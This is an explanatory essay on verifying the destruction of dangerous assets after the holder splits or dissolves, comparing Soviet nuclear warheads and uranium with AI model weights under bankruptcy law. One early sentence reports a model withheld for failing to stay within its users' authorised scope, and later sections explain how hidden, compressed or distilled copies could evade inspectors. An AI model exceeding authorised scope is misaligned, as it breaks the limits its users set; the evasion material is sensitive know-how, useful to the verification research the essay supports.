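# Verifying the destruction of dangerous assets after their holder splits or dissolves, from nuclear warheads to AI model weights

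## The problem and an example

Governments and companies sometimes hold things that others want destroyed, such as nuclear warheads, nerve gas or uranium for bombs. Over several decades, diplomats and engineers have worked out ways to arrange the destruction between parties that do not trust each other. The holder agrees to give the thing up, usually for something in return, and an outsider checks that it is gone. This is called verification, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on.

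All of this gets harder when the holder breaks up. A state can dissolve, or a company can divide or go bankrupt, while its dangerous property remains. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, newly independent Ukraine had an estimated 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, and the last of them left for Russia only in 1996. Ukraine was one of the Soviet Union's successors. A successor, whether to a state or a company, is a body that takes over the holder's territory, property, staff or duties.

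Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon provide another case. Developers already hold models back on safety grounds. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decided against releasing a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, said the model fell short on staying within the scope its users had authorised. Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills describes debates about keeping such models for internal use and about whether to train new ones at all. Destroying a model would go further, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping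 a model internal doesn't make it safe", and anyone who accepts that has a reason to ask for more than restricted access.

No published proposal appears to deal with destroying an AI model after its developer splits or dissolves. Lawyers have written about who gets a failed AI company's assets, and researchers have written about how rival states could check each other's AI programmes, but the two groups seem to have had little contact.

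### What a break-up does to the evidence

An inspector visiting an intact company knows whom to ask. One security department keeps the access logs, and one management signs the statement and takes the blame if it turns out to be false.

After a break-up, the records end up in different places. *The New Distressed Asset*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, counts a failed AI company's chat archives, code repositories and internal emails among its most valuable remaining assets, because other AI developers want them as training data. An inspector would also search these records to learn who copied a model, when, and to which machine. They may go to a buyer who has no interest in tracing copies, while the engineers who remember what the records leave out take jobs elsewhere.

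It also becomes unclear who has the duty, or even the right, to destroy anything. In an American bankruptcy, the first task is to work out what belongs to the "estate", the pool of property available to pay the company's debts. The estate includes nearly every legal or equitable interest the company had on the day it filed. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that working this out is not simple for AI, because a company's own code and data may be bound up with licensed parts, or with model weights, data and computing services that depend on third parties. So two people can each say in good faith that a copy is not theirs to delete.

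Some outsiders may even have a right to keep theirs. When a bankrupt company drops a licence it has granted, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the licensee of "intellectual property" keep its rights if it goes on paying royalties. Baker Donelson, another law firm, thinks a licence to model weights protected as a trade secret likely qualifies. If so, US law could let a customer go on using a model that both the failed developer and its buyers wanted gone.

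A split can also make two halves of a company competitors from their first day, even though their staff used to share passwords. Each half knows well what the other's engineers are able to hide. Neither can easily vouch for itself, because a manager who arrived with the split may not know what someone at the old company did two years earlier.

### Uranium and files

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of an enormous list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. The program that uses the weights is fairly small. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

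In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to move. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it afterwards takes a single cluster of only a few. A thief or a dishonest successor with a copy of the weights can therefore use the model while avoiding nearly all of the expense of making it.

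Training also routinely produces copies. Because a run can last for months and machines fail, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and an engineer can resume training from it. Meanwhile, as Barnett describes, many instances of the weights sit on different chips at the same time. Even if no one has stolen the model, it is therefore stored in many places when training ends.

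Highly enriched uranium (HEU) behaves very differently. Natural uranium contains less than 1% U-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. *22 U.S.C. § 6324* (2017) defines HEU as uranium enriched to 20% or more, and weapons usually use about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of U-235 contained in HEU. The online glossary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, after allowing for manufacturing losses. Commentators often read it as enough for one bomb, as does a passage quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). That much U-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium metal at 90% enrichment,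 or 125 kilograms at 20%.

An inspector can check those kilograms because uranium does not multiply in storage. If a plant took in 500 kilograms and can show only 470, the other 30 are somewhere else, and the plant has to explain the difference. Professionals keep these accounts, and the same section of the U.S. Code defines a demanding form of the work, in which frequent physical inventories and instruments in the process track the location and quantity of material continuously. A warhead is even easier to track because it exists only once, so taking it out of a bunker leaves one fewer inside.

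Files cannot be accounted for this way. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged and produces an identical copy, so examining either one cannot reveal that the other exists. The computer may log the copying, but a log is also a file, and whoever administers the machine can often turn it off or edit it. Nothing limits the number of copies, so there is no expected total that would show one is missing. This is why Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

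The contrast between warheads and model weights has limits, because a state can hide a warhead it never listed, and counting the listed ones would not reveal it. But building that warhead took a factory and uranium or plutonium from a finite stock, whereas making a hidden copy of a model takes a drive and a quarter of an hour.

### Four steps

Any arrangement for removing a dangerous asset has to complete four steps. These steps are more a way to organize the analysis than a legal formula, and real agreements often combine them.

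1. **Declaration.** The holder or its successor lists what exists and where it is. The list can fail on correctness, if an item is not what the list claims, or on completeness, if something is missing from it. An inspector can test correctness by going to look at the items. Completeness is about everything the list leaves out, and there the inspector does not know where to go.
2. **Custody.** Between the listing and the destruction, somebody has to keep the items where they are. Inspectors speak of a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item from one check to the next. For uranium, custody means that nothing leaves. For weights it also has to mean that nobody reads them, because reading a file is enough to copy it.
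3. **Destruction.** Somebody makes the asset unusable, in a way that the others accept as final.
4. **Confirmation.** The parties who were not in control get evidence that the destruction took place, and that it covered everything.

An arrangement can succeed at three steps and still be worthless. Suppose a company declares three drives that hold a dangerous AI model, inspectors seal them the same afternoon, and a furnace melts them in front of witnesses from both sides. If an engineer took a fourth copy home the month before, the model still exists, even though every document about the three drives is accurate.

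### Who takes part

The successors' promises matter most, and the successors also have the strongest reason to cheat. There is often also a payer, a government or company that will pay to have the asset destroyed, as the United States did when it helped fund the dismantling in Ukraine. The payer wants proof that the work was done, which makes it a natural ally of the inspector, who checks on behalf of parties that cannot check for themselves. The successors have to trust the inspector too, since someone who can examine every machine in a company can also learn its secrets or steal the weights.

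Creditors have reason to oppose destruction because they want their money back, and a model that was expensive to train may be the most valuable thing the company can sell. Destroying it would reduce what they recover unless somebody compensated them. This may not be a remote worry for AI developers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its revenue depends largely on usage while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. The prospectus also named Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom as suppliers of its computing infrastructure.

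Firms of that sort may also be hosts, meaning outsiders who keep the asset on their machines. Warheads have hosts in a loose sense, as Ukraine was for a few years, but a model can have a dozen at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers customers models from many developers through a service named Bedrock. AWS explains in *Data protection*, a page of the service's documentation, that it makes a deep copy of each developer's model software in accounts that its own staff own and operate, with one account per developer in every region where the service runs. The developer has no access to those accounts. This is a sensible way to protect customers' data, but it also means that a developer trying to confirm destruction cannot inspect the copies of its own model, and would have to take the host's word or get the host to let an inspector in.

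### One model, two companies

In an invented example, a developer has trained a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte, and its directors have concluded that the model is too dangerous to keep. The declaration lists copies in the developer's own data centre, on a cloud host's machines, and on the machines of an outside partner that has been testing the model. Before anyone destroys a copy, the developer splits into two companies, A and B. The two distrust each other but agree that neither will keep the model. A secret copy would still be worth 100 million dollars to either company.

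The figures are made up, though the terabyte is about right for large models today. The 100 million dollars is a round number for everything a hidden copy might bring, whether from a buyer abroad, private use inside the company, or help with building the next model. This last use may be the hardest to spot. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress by running, without a large new training run that outsiders could notice.

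Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The laboratory is only a loose parallel to the outside partner, because it uses the model for national security research and does not test it for OpenAI. But the case shows that a copy can end up somewhere an inspector working for A and B would need a security clearance to enter.

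After the split, if A takes over the data centre, B has to rely on A or an inspector to learn what happens there. If B takes over the contract with the cloud host, A has to rely on B or an inspector in the same way. The testing partner signed its agreement with a company that no longer exists in its old form, and it may not feel bound by a deal between A and B. Checkpoints from the training run may sit on backup drives that neither company remembers. Even if A has deleted everything it had, it can show B three empty places, but it could show the same thing if it had kept a drive in a safe.

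## Who holds the asset after a split or dissolution

After a company splits into A and B, different parties may have physical possession of its AI model, legal ownership of it, and the knowledge needed to run it. A may run the data centre that stores a copy, B may have the contract that makes it the legal owner, and the only people who still know how to log in and start the model may be two engineers who have since joined a third company. Before the split, one organisation had all three, so nobody had a reason to think of them separately.

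Physical possession means having the asset in one's own building or machine, behind one's own guards. Legal ownership is the right to sell it, keep it or order its destruction. The ability to use it means being able to launch the warhead or run the model. Anyone arranging the asset's destruction needs the owner's consent and the possessor's cooperation, and faces the most danger from whoever can use it. When the Soviet Union dissolved, possession, ownership and the ability to use its nuclear weapons went to different parties, which disagreed for two years about who held which.

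### The Soviet arsenal after 1991

At the end of 1991, more than 4,500 Soviet nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, according to Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the later negotiations (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*). More than half were tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield. The last of the tactical weapons left for Russia in May 1992.

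Estimates of the strategic (long-range) warheads in Ukraine run from about 1,700 to 1,900. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, list 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten, a total of 1,240 warheads. The rest were for cruise missiles carried by bombers, and the estimates probably differ because crews kept those warheads in storage. Belarus had 81 single-warhead SS-25s, and Kazakhstan had SS-18s with ten warheads each. The Soviet Union had recorded only 54 missiles in Belarus in September 1990, according to Skootsky (1995) in *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, and another 27 apparently arrived later.

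The ability to use these weapons stayed in Moscow. In December 1991 most of the former republics formed the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) and put the strategic weapons under a joint command headed by a Soviet marshal, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. The presidents of the four republics with weapons were supposed to decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line. It is unclear whether the three non-Russian presidents could block a launch. The Arms Control Association says they had a veto, while Skootsky says Russia would decide after consulting them. Kazakhstan's president claimed that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency. In any case, the telephone was not connected to the launch system, which required a physical key and a six-digit code.

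Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked for a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch from Ukrainian territory. In April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance, told the country's Defence Council that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk settled for a spoken code shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto. It depended on Mikhtyuk keeping his word to Kyiv if Moscow ordered a launch, and no crisis ever tested it.

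Possession was harder to establish than one would expect. Until autumn 1993, US State Department officials believed that Moscow controlled the three central storage sites for warheads in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials then told them that Ukrainian personnel ran the sites alone. Thirty years later, a book by Budjeryn, a leading historian of the episode, still said that Moscow had kept control. Retired Russian officers had confirmed the Ukrainian account to Pifer, and said they had trusted their old comrades to act responsibly. In her reply Budjeryn accepts the correction, citing the memoir of a general who had commanded a missile division in Ukraine and who wrote that the sites came under the Ukrainian armed forces in 1992.

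Anyone who held the tactical weapons may have been close to being able to use them. The general who headed Russia's nuclear weapons directorate has written that until 1993 some of the country's forces lacked permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a warhead from working without authorisation. Polina Sinovets, another of the reviewers, thinks Moscow's doubts on this point explain why it was so anxious to get the tactical weapons out.

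### Who owned the warheads

In September 1991 Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, claimed ownership of all Soviet assets on Ukrainian territory. The foreign ministry concluded in a December 1992 memorandum that at least four republics had an equal right to become nuclear states as successors of the Soviet Union. Ukrainian officials disagreed about what ownership meant. Sinovets and Budjeryn found that for President Kravchuk and the ministry it meant a right to security guarantees and to compensation for the uranium in the warheads. Yuriy Kostenko, the minister who led a parliamentary working group on the question, held that Ukraine was already a nuclear state in fact and in law, and he wanted to keep the SS-24 missiles until they wore out.

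Russian officials answered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits who may have such weapons, has only two categories of state, nuclear and non-nuclear, so there could be no temporary owner. *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* objects more simply that Moscow had placed its forces in Ukraine and never ceded them. Belarus's leader agreed that Russia was the owner, although his government still wanted compensation. In January 1993 Shaposhnikov said, "At present they are controlled by me and I am not a state," and argued that the weapons had to belong to some state.

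American diplomats found this debate unproductive. Pifer explains that they accepted Ukraine's right to the commercial value of the uranium, dealt with Kyiv as though the missiles and bombers were Ukrainian, and left open who owned the warheads. This looks like the most reusable idea in the episode, because rival claimants do not have to settle who owns an asset if they all agree on what should happen to it.

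The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 divided the Soviet inheritance in a similar way. It dealt with START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their strategic weapons. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Washington and Moscow would have preferred to keep the treaty between themselves, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan insisted on joining. The protocol made all three successors to the Soviet duties under START I, and in return they undertook to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". They also agreed to eliminate the strategic weapons on their territory within seven years, according to the Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process*. The three states therefore had a duty to disarm before anyone had settled who owned the weapons. But full membership of a strategic arms treaty made their status in the meantime even more ambiguous,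 as Sinovets and Budjeryn point out.

On 27 April 1993, 162 deputies of the Rada signed a statement demanding that it confirm Ukraine's ownership of the weapons before discussing START I. According to the Arms Control Association, the statement set 13 preconditions, including security assurances, foreign aid for dismantling and compensation for the nuclear material, and said Ukraine would give up only 36% of its delivery vehicles and 42% of its warheads. Skootsky dates the percentages to 18 November 1993, when the Rada ratified START I with conditions by 254 votes to 9, as do Sinovets and Budjeryn. The later date is more likely, since Sinovets and Budjeryn cite the resolution. If Ukraine had 1,900 strategic warheads, a 42% cut would have left it with about 1,100. The Rada dropped the conditions in February 1994, after the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States had signed the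 Trilateral Statement.

Possession of warheads gave Ukraine bargaining power. In October 1993, Ukrainian customs officials held two warheads at a railway station near Kyiv for 17 days because the export forms did not confirm that Russia would pay for them.

### Could Ukraine have used them?

In December 1992 Russian officers said that Ukraine was trying to break the launch codes and could succeed in six months to a year. US intelligence gave a similar warning the next spring. Ukraine's defence minister denied it, and in October 1993 Kravchuk said that his country had the scientific means to launch the missiles but had not set itself that task. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months and treats Ukraine's ability as a fact. Sinovets and Budjeryn found estimates between 6 and 18 months, but they call the evidence on Ukraine's technical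 ability mixed and note that real Ukrainian attempts are hard to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm.

Ukraine may have had better ways to gain control of the weapons than breaking the codes. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought it would be easiest to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24 missiles, which a Ukrainian factory had made. But the SS-24 could not hit anything nearer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out targets in European Russia. The SS-19 could have reached Moscow, but its makers were in Russia, its fuel was highly toxic, and its service life was due to end in 1998. Ukrainian airmen apparently already had custody of the bombers' cruise missiles, whose coded locks Blair dismissed as "gimmicks designed to buy time".

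Maintaining an arsenal would have been harder than seizing one. According to Budjeryn's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, in Arms Control Today, Russia was the only one of the four republics that could design and produce warheads. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that building the country's own guidance system, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost about $3 billion. The existing warheads would expire within five to ten years. The chief of the general staff at the time says nobody ever asked his officers to plan for taking control.

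On this evidence, Ukraine could probably have made some of the weapons usable within a year or two, but its leaders did not want to spend the money or accept the isolation. The Russian codes might have done no more than delay anyone who had the missiles and good engineers.

### When the holder is a bankrupt company

In an American bankruptcy, a judge decides disputes over who owns an asset. A company can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code to try to reorganise, or under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells its assets and pays the creditors. Neither chapter was designed with model weights in mind, and Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) warns that bankruptcy law and practice have yet to adapt fully to AI.

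Weights enter the process as intangible property. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that they are usually protected, if at all, by trade secret law, which requires the company to have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Distressed companies have often cut their security staff and budgets, so they may have trouble showing that they did. A successor's claim to a stray copy therefore gets weaker just when copies are most likely to have strayed, whereas title to a warhead never depended on how well it was guarded.

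Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee, or a company still running itself in bankruptcy, sell assets with the court's approval, often "free and clear" of other people's claims. The buyer gets no better title than the estate had, and customers who have elected to keep their licences under section 365(n) generally keep them after the sale. The sale order transfers title but doesn't delete any files, so copies remain on the seller's backup drives and its hosts' machines.

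Section 365 covers contracts under which both sides still have work to do, including most model licences and cloud agreements. The bankrupt company may keep such a contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it. Many AI companies have built their product by fine-tuning somebody else's model, which means training it further for a special purpose. If the licence for the underlying model is non-exclusive, the company generally cannot transfer it without the licensor's consent, and courts disagree about whether it can even keep the licence for its own use. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, does not allow this, while the First Circuit, in New England, allows it as long as the company does not propose a transfer. A company that filed in San Francisco could therefore lose the right to run its own product, when the same company in Boston would have kept it. In both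 cases the weights would still be on the company's disks, and a licensor who wanted them deleted would have plenty of bargaining power but no way to check that the company had deleted them.

Section 554 lets a trustee abandon property that burdens the estate or has little value to it, and the property then normally goes back to the bankrupt company. This could be the worst outcome for dangerous weights, because by then the company may be a shell with no staff to guard the server. The Supreme Court limited abandonment in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about contaminated waste oil. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A court might extend that reasoning to a model, but only if a legislature had already passed a law identifying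 the hazard.

Courts have had few chances to rule on these questions. The first prominent AI insolvency of recent years began in June 2025, when Engineer.ai Corp., the parent of the app-building company Builder.ai, entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware. According to Baker Donelson, the case largely concerned allegations of fraud and inflated claims about the company's AI, so it did little to settle how courts will treat weights.

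### A demand to destroy the best asset

A Chapter 7 trustee's job is to turn the estate into money for the creditors. Spencer Fane writes that a heavily fine-tuned model can represent tens of millions of dollars of computing and labour. A trustee who deleted such a model because a few engineers called it dangerous would be destroying property that could be sold to pay the creditors, who could ask the judge to hold the trustee responsible.

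Public authorities could override the trustee, but only if they had a law to rely on. The nearest precedent is a privacy dispute from 2025, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and tried to sell its customers' genetic data. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the judge held that the Bankruptcy Code's rules on selling personal data do not displace state privacy statutes. The data was still sold, to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder. A consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent officer who advises the court on sales of personal data, also took part, but Spencer Fane notes that the ombudsman cannot veto a sale. If a state had banned possession of a certain kind of model, it could probably stop a sale on similar grounds. Without such a ban, officials could ask the judge to refuse the highest bidder, but they would struggle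 to give a legal reason.

Alternatively, a government or foundation could buy the weights in a section 363 sale and destroy them. In the invented example, this might cost $100 million or more because rival bidders would want to use the model. A lender with a lien on the weights would normally collect first from the proceeds, but Baker Donelson cautions that standard descriptions of collateral may not cover weights. The buyer would own the model and could sue anyone who kept a copy without permission, but the trustee could promise to hand over or wipe only the copies under the estate's control.

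A solvent company that splits in two has more freedom. It has no trustee, and its directors can require the asset's destruction in the separation agreement before either half has its own creditors and investors. Shareholders may object, but persuading one board before the split is easier than persuading two afterward.

### Who may have a copy

The Soviet strategic weapons were at known bases, even if people were wrong about who guarded them. Someone tracing a model has to work out who has it from contracts, logs and people's memories. The table lists the likely holders.

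| Who | Why they may have a copy | Claim to keep it | Able to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor companies | Data centres, backups, old checkpoints | Ownership, if an agreement or a court gave it to them | Yes |
| Cloud host | Serves the model to customers | Only what the hosting contract allows | Yes, though the contract may forbid it |
| Licensee | Runs the model on its own machines | Possibly section 365(n) | Yes |
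| Outside tester | Evaluated the model before release | Only what the testing contract allows | Yes, if it received the weights |
| Escrow agent | Stores a copy for customers in case the developer fails | The escrow contract, which may require release to customers | Perhaps not, but the customers could |
| Buyer of used equipment | Disks that nobody wiped | Owns the disk but not the weights | Yes, if the files are unencrypted |
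| Former staff or thieves | Personal drives, stolen files | None | Yes, with a few rented chips |

Escrow would be a particular problem for inspectors. A neutral third party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it to the customer if the developer becomes insolvent. Baker Donelson recommends escrow to companies that depend on a vendor's model and reports that it is gaining traction. It is sensible insurance for the customer, but the customer would receive a new copy just when an inspector would want every existing copy to stay where it is.

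An inspector should ask testers early on what they received. Many testers use a model through the developer's servers and never get the weights, so their answer may be enough to take them off the list. Former staff are harder to rule out because, although they have no right to a copy, no continuing contract lets A or B search their drives at home. An inspector could interview them and compare their accounts with the old access logs, if whoever bought the logs allows it.

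Nearly everyone in the table who has the weights file can also use it. In this respect, weights are like the tactical nuclear weapons that Moscow worried about in early 1992.

### Encrypted weights and someone else's key

Encryption can also separate possession from use. Suppose that before the split the developer encrypts every copy of its model, and then A takes the files and B takes the only key. Neither can run the model alone. This resembles the missiles in Ukraine with their codes in Moscow, but B's control would be stronger than Moscow's was. Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the guidance system, because the rest of the missile would still have worked. Nobody knows a similar way around good modern encryption, so even skilled engineers at A could not use the files without the key. B could therefore block A from using the model, a power Kravchuk sought over the missiles but could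 not get.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The key is a small piece of data, so any of B's staff with access to it could copy it quickly. The weights also normally have to be decrypted in the chips' memory for the model to run, so someone who operated it before the split may have saved an unencrypted copy, and encrypting the remaining copies would not affect that one. Joint custody, in which no party can use the asset alone, has the same problem with copies that leaked earlier.

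If A then went bankrupt, its trustee would have a terabyte file that nobody could use without B's key, and might abandon it as worthless. The trustee could also argue that the key belongs to the estate and ask the court to make B hand it over. A judge who agreed would reunite the file and the key for the benefit of A's creditors, making the model usable again. To guard against this, B could get clear title to the key in the separation agreement. B could also destroy the key, which would leave A with possession, and perhaps full ownership, of a file that nobody could open.

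## What counts as destruction

If B destroys the only key to the encrypted model on A's disks, nobody can run the model, even though A still has all the data. The model remains as usable as ever if A wipes its disks but an engineer has a copy at home. What happens to a particular object is therefore a poor guide to whether the asset is gone, and it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to get the asset back.

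An asset counts as destroyed when anyone who wanted it back would have to spend about as much as it would take to make one from nothing. The first amount, the recovery cost, is the price of the cheapest route to a working equivalent, starting from whatever is left. The second, the fresh cost, is what the same party would pay to start from nothing. An asset whose recovery cost is 1% of its fresh cost is only out of use. Money is the easiest unit for this comparison, but time also matters, as does whether outsiders would notice the work.

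People often call an asset destroyed when it could easily be recovered. Removal hands the asset to another holder, as when Ukraine's warheads went to Russia. Disabling breaks or takes away a replaceable part, such as a missile's guidance unit. Withdrawal from service means the holder stops using the asset but keeps it intact, as with a bomber parked in a hangar. Dilution mixes a dangerous material with a harmless one, and someone with the right equipment can separate them again. Any of these may be the best the parties can agree on, but none should earn the payment or trust that destruction would.

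### Warheads, uranium and silos

Technicians dismantle a warhead by separating the explosives from the core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The core survives, and a country with a warhead factory can build it into a new weapon. Russia had such factories, so rebuilding a dismantled warhead would have cost it far less than making one from scratch. Ukraine had no such factories and, after 1996, no cores, so it would have had to pay nearly the full cost of a new weapon. Dismantling was therefore close to destruction for Ukraine but fell far short of it for Russia. An agreement has to specify whose costs it counts. For model weights, it should count everyone's, because anyone who finds the file can use it.

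For uranium, the costs are easier to calculate. Enrichment plants measure their effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, a plant needs

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the plant leaves 0.3% U-235 in the waste, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 SWU starting from natural uranium. Starting from uranium at 4.4%, a typical grade for reactor fuel, it takes about 61. Down-blending bomb-grade uranium to reactor grade therefore undoes only about a third of the enrichment work. The 28 kilograms that contain one significant quantity would take about 5,400 SWU to make from scratch and about 1,700 to recover.

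Down-blending works well in practice because few parties own an enrichment plant, and one that does would have to re-enrich the uranium under inspection. It is weakest against a state that already has centrifuges.

A missile silo that has been blown up or dug out is more thoroughly destroyed than down-blended uranium, because the rubble is of little help in building a new one and recovery costs nearly as much as starting afresh. But a silo is mostly concrete and steel, and a large state could afford a replacement. Destruction can't make an asset more expensive to recover than to build new, so it achieves little when building new is cheap. The treaty parties could accept this for silos because building one takes months of digging that satellites can see.

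### Switching a model off

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration had directed the company to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and that Anthropic said this effectively forced it to disable the models for everyone. The company understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

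Anthropic complained that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Unlike a car recall, however, the suspension returned nothing to the maker, because customers had never had the weights. They had only sent requests to a service, and they lost access to it. As Anthropic described it, the directive was about access, so the weights stayed where they were. When the suspension was later reversed, Anthropic could offer the same models again without any new training.

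The June suspension was a withdrawal from service that could be reversed with almost no effort. That was an advantage because the danger was in dispute. Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence and called the episode a misunderstanding. If the government had forced it to delete the weights, that decision could not have been easily reversed. But withdrawal reassures a rival company or a foreign state less than deletion does, because they have to keep trusting whoever holds the weights.

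Deleting the weights means making every copy unreadable, including the checkpoints and the copies on other companies' machines. Ordinary deletion may not destroy even one copy, since it can leave data on a disk until something overwrites it.

### Unlearning

A model may be dangerous because of a small part of what it has learned, such as how to make a virus more contagious. Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data while keeping the rest of the model working. Much of the research responds to privacy laws that let people ask companies to erase data about them, but the methods would also appeal to the owner of an expensive and dangerous model.

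Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, survey the ways of checking whether unlearning has worked. They distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. Suppose a training procedure A produces a model from a dataset D, and the developer wants it to forget a part of the data, D_f. Training involves chance, so A would give a slightly different model each time. Unlearning is exact if the new model could just as well have come from running A on the remaining data alone:

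w′ ~ A(D \ D_f)

Here w′ stands for the weights after unlearning, and the symbol ~ means "drawn from the same range of models, with the same probabilities".

The surest way to make a model forget some of its training data is to retrain it from scratch without that data, which costs as much as a new model. A cheaper method, SISA, requires planning before training starts, so it doesn't work on a model already trained in the ordinary way on all the data at once. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate smaller model on each, and combines the ten. To remove something in the fourth part, the developer retrains only the fourth model, which takes about a tenth of the work.

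Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until they, or the model's answers, are close to what retraining would have produced. It takes far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to tell how much of the unwanted data's influence remains. Some checks study the model's answers to questions, while others examine the weights. Xue and colleagues report an experiment by another group in which the same model passed one check and failed another. They warn that a company could publish only the favorable results, and that some checks have flaws that would let a dishonest company keep the data's influence and still pass.

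Unlearning is therefore closest to dilution. It may make the model less dangerous while preserving most of its value, and nobody can be sure how hard it would be to reverse. It also produces a new set of weights without deleting the old one. If A and B agreed to unlearn the dangerous part of their model, they would still have to find and delete every copy of the original, then agree on whether the new version was safe.

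### Near-copies

A search for files identical to the original weights would miss several things that are nearly as useful. Each matters to the extent that it makes the dangerous ability easier to recover.

A fine-tuned version of a model normally keeps most of what the original could do. Even if it was fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests, someone else can train it again to comply. Recovering the original's abilities this way costs a small fraction of what it would cost to train a new model from scratch, so the parties should treat a fine-tuned version as a copy. Sometimes the fine-tuner saves only the changes, in a small separate file. That file is of little use without the original, so it stops being a problem once the original is gone.

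Compressed copies are a similar case. Engineers often store each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would shrink the 1-terabyte file in the invented example to about 250 gigabytes. The compressed model loses some accuracy, and nobody can restore the lost digits, but it would still be useful to a thief. Almost every number in it differs from the original, so an inspector who searched the disks for an exact match would miss it.

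Distillation is harder to classify. Someone trains a smaller model to imitate a large number of the original model's answers. The smaller model contains none of the original weights, and the person who makes it may never have had them. How much of the dangerous ability it picks up depends on what the answers cover. In *The Deletion Remedy*, a law article about orders to delete models, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that an existing model can help a company train later ones. He cites a project in which researchers trained face-analysis software on artificial images that other models had helped produce.

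Because of distillation, a model's saved outputs can also be dangerous after its weights are deleted. If companies A and B deleted the weights and a trustee then sold the model's chat archives, the buyer could train an imitation on them and might recover some of the deleted model's capabilities.

The training data and code make up the recipe. A successor that kept them would still have to pay for the computing, but it could skip the experiments and failed runs that preceded the successful one. Its recovery cost would be lower than an outsider's fresh cost, by an amount that only the old developer's accounts could show. The engineers also remember some of the recipe, and no agreement can erase what they know.

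A and B could deal with these cases by writing a threshold into their agreement. For example, they might require the destruction of anything that would cut the cost of rebuilding the model by more than half. Fine-tuned and compressed versions would clearly have to be destroyed. The companies would need tests to decide whether a distilled model meets the threshold, and they would probably argue about the code, since each will want to use it for its next product.

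### The falling price of a new model

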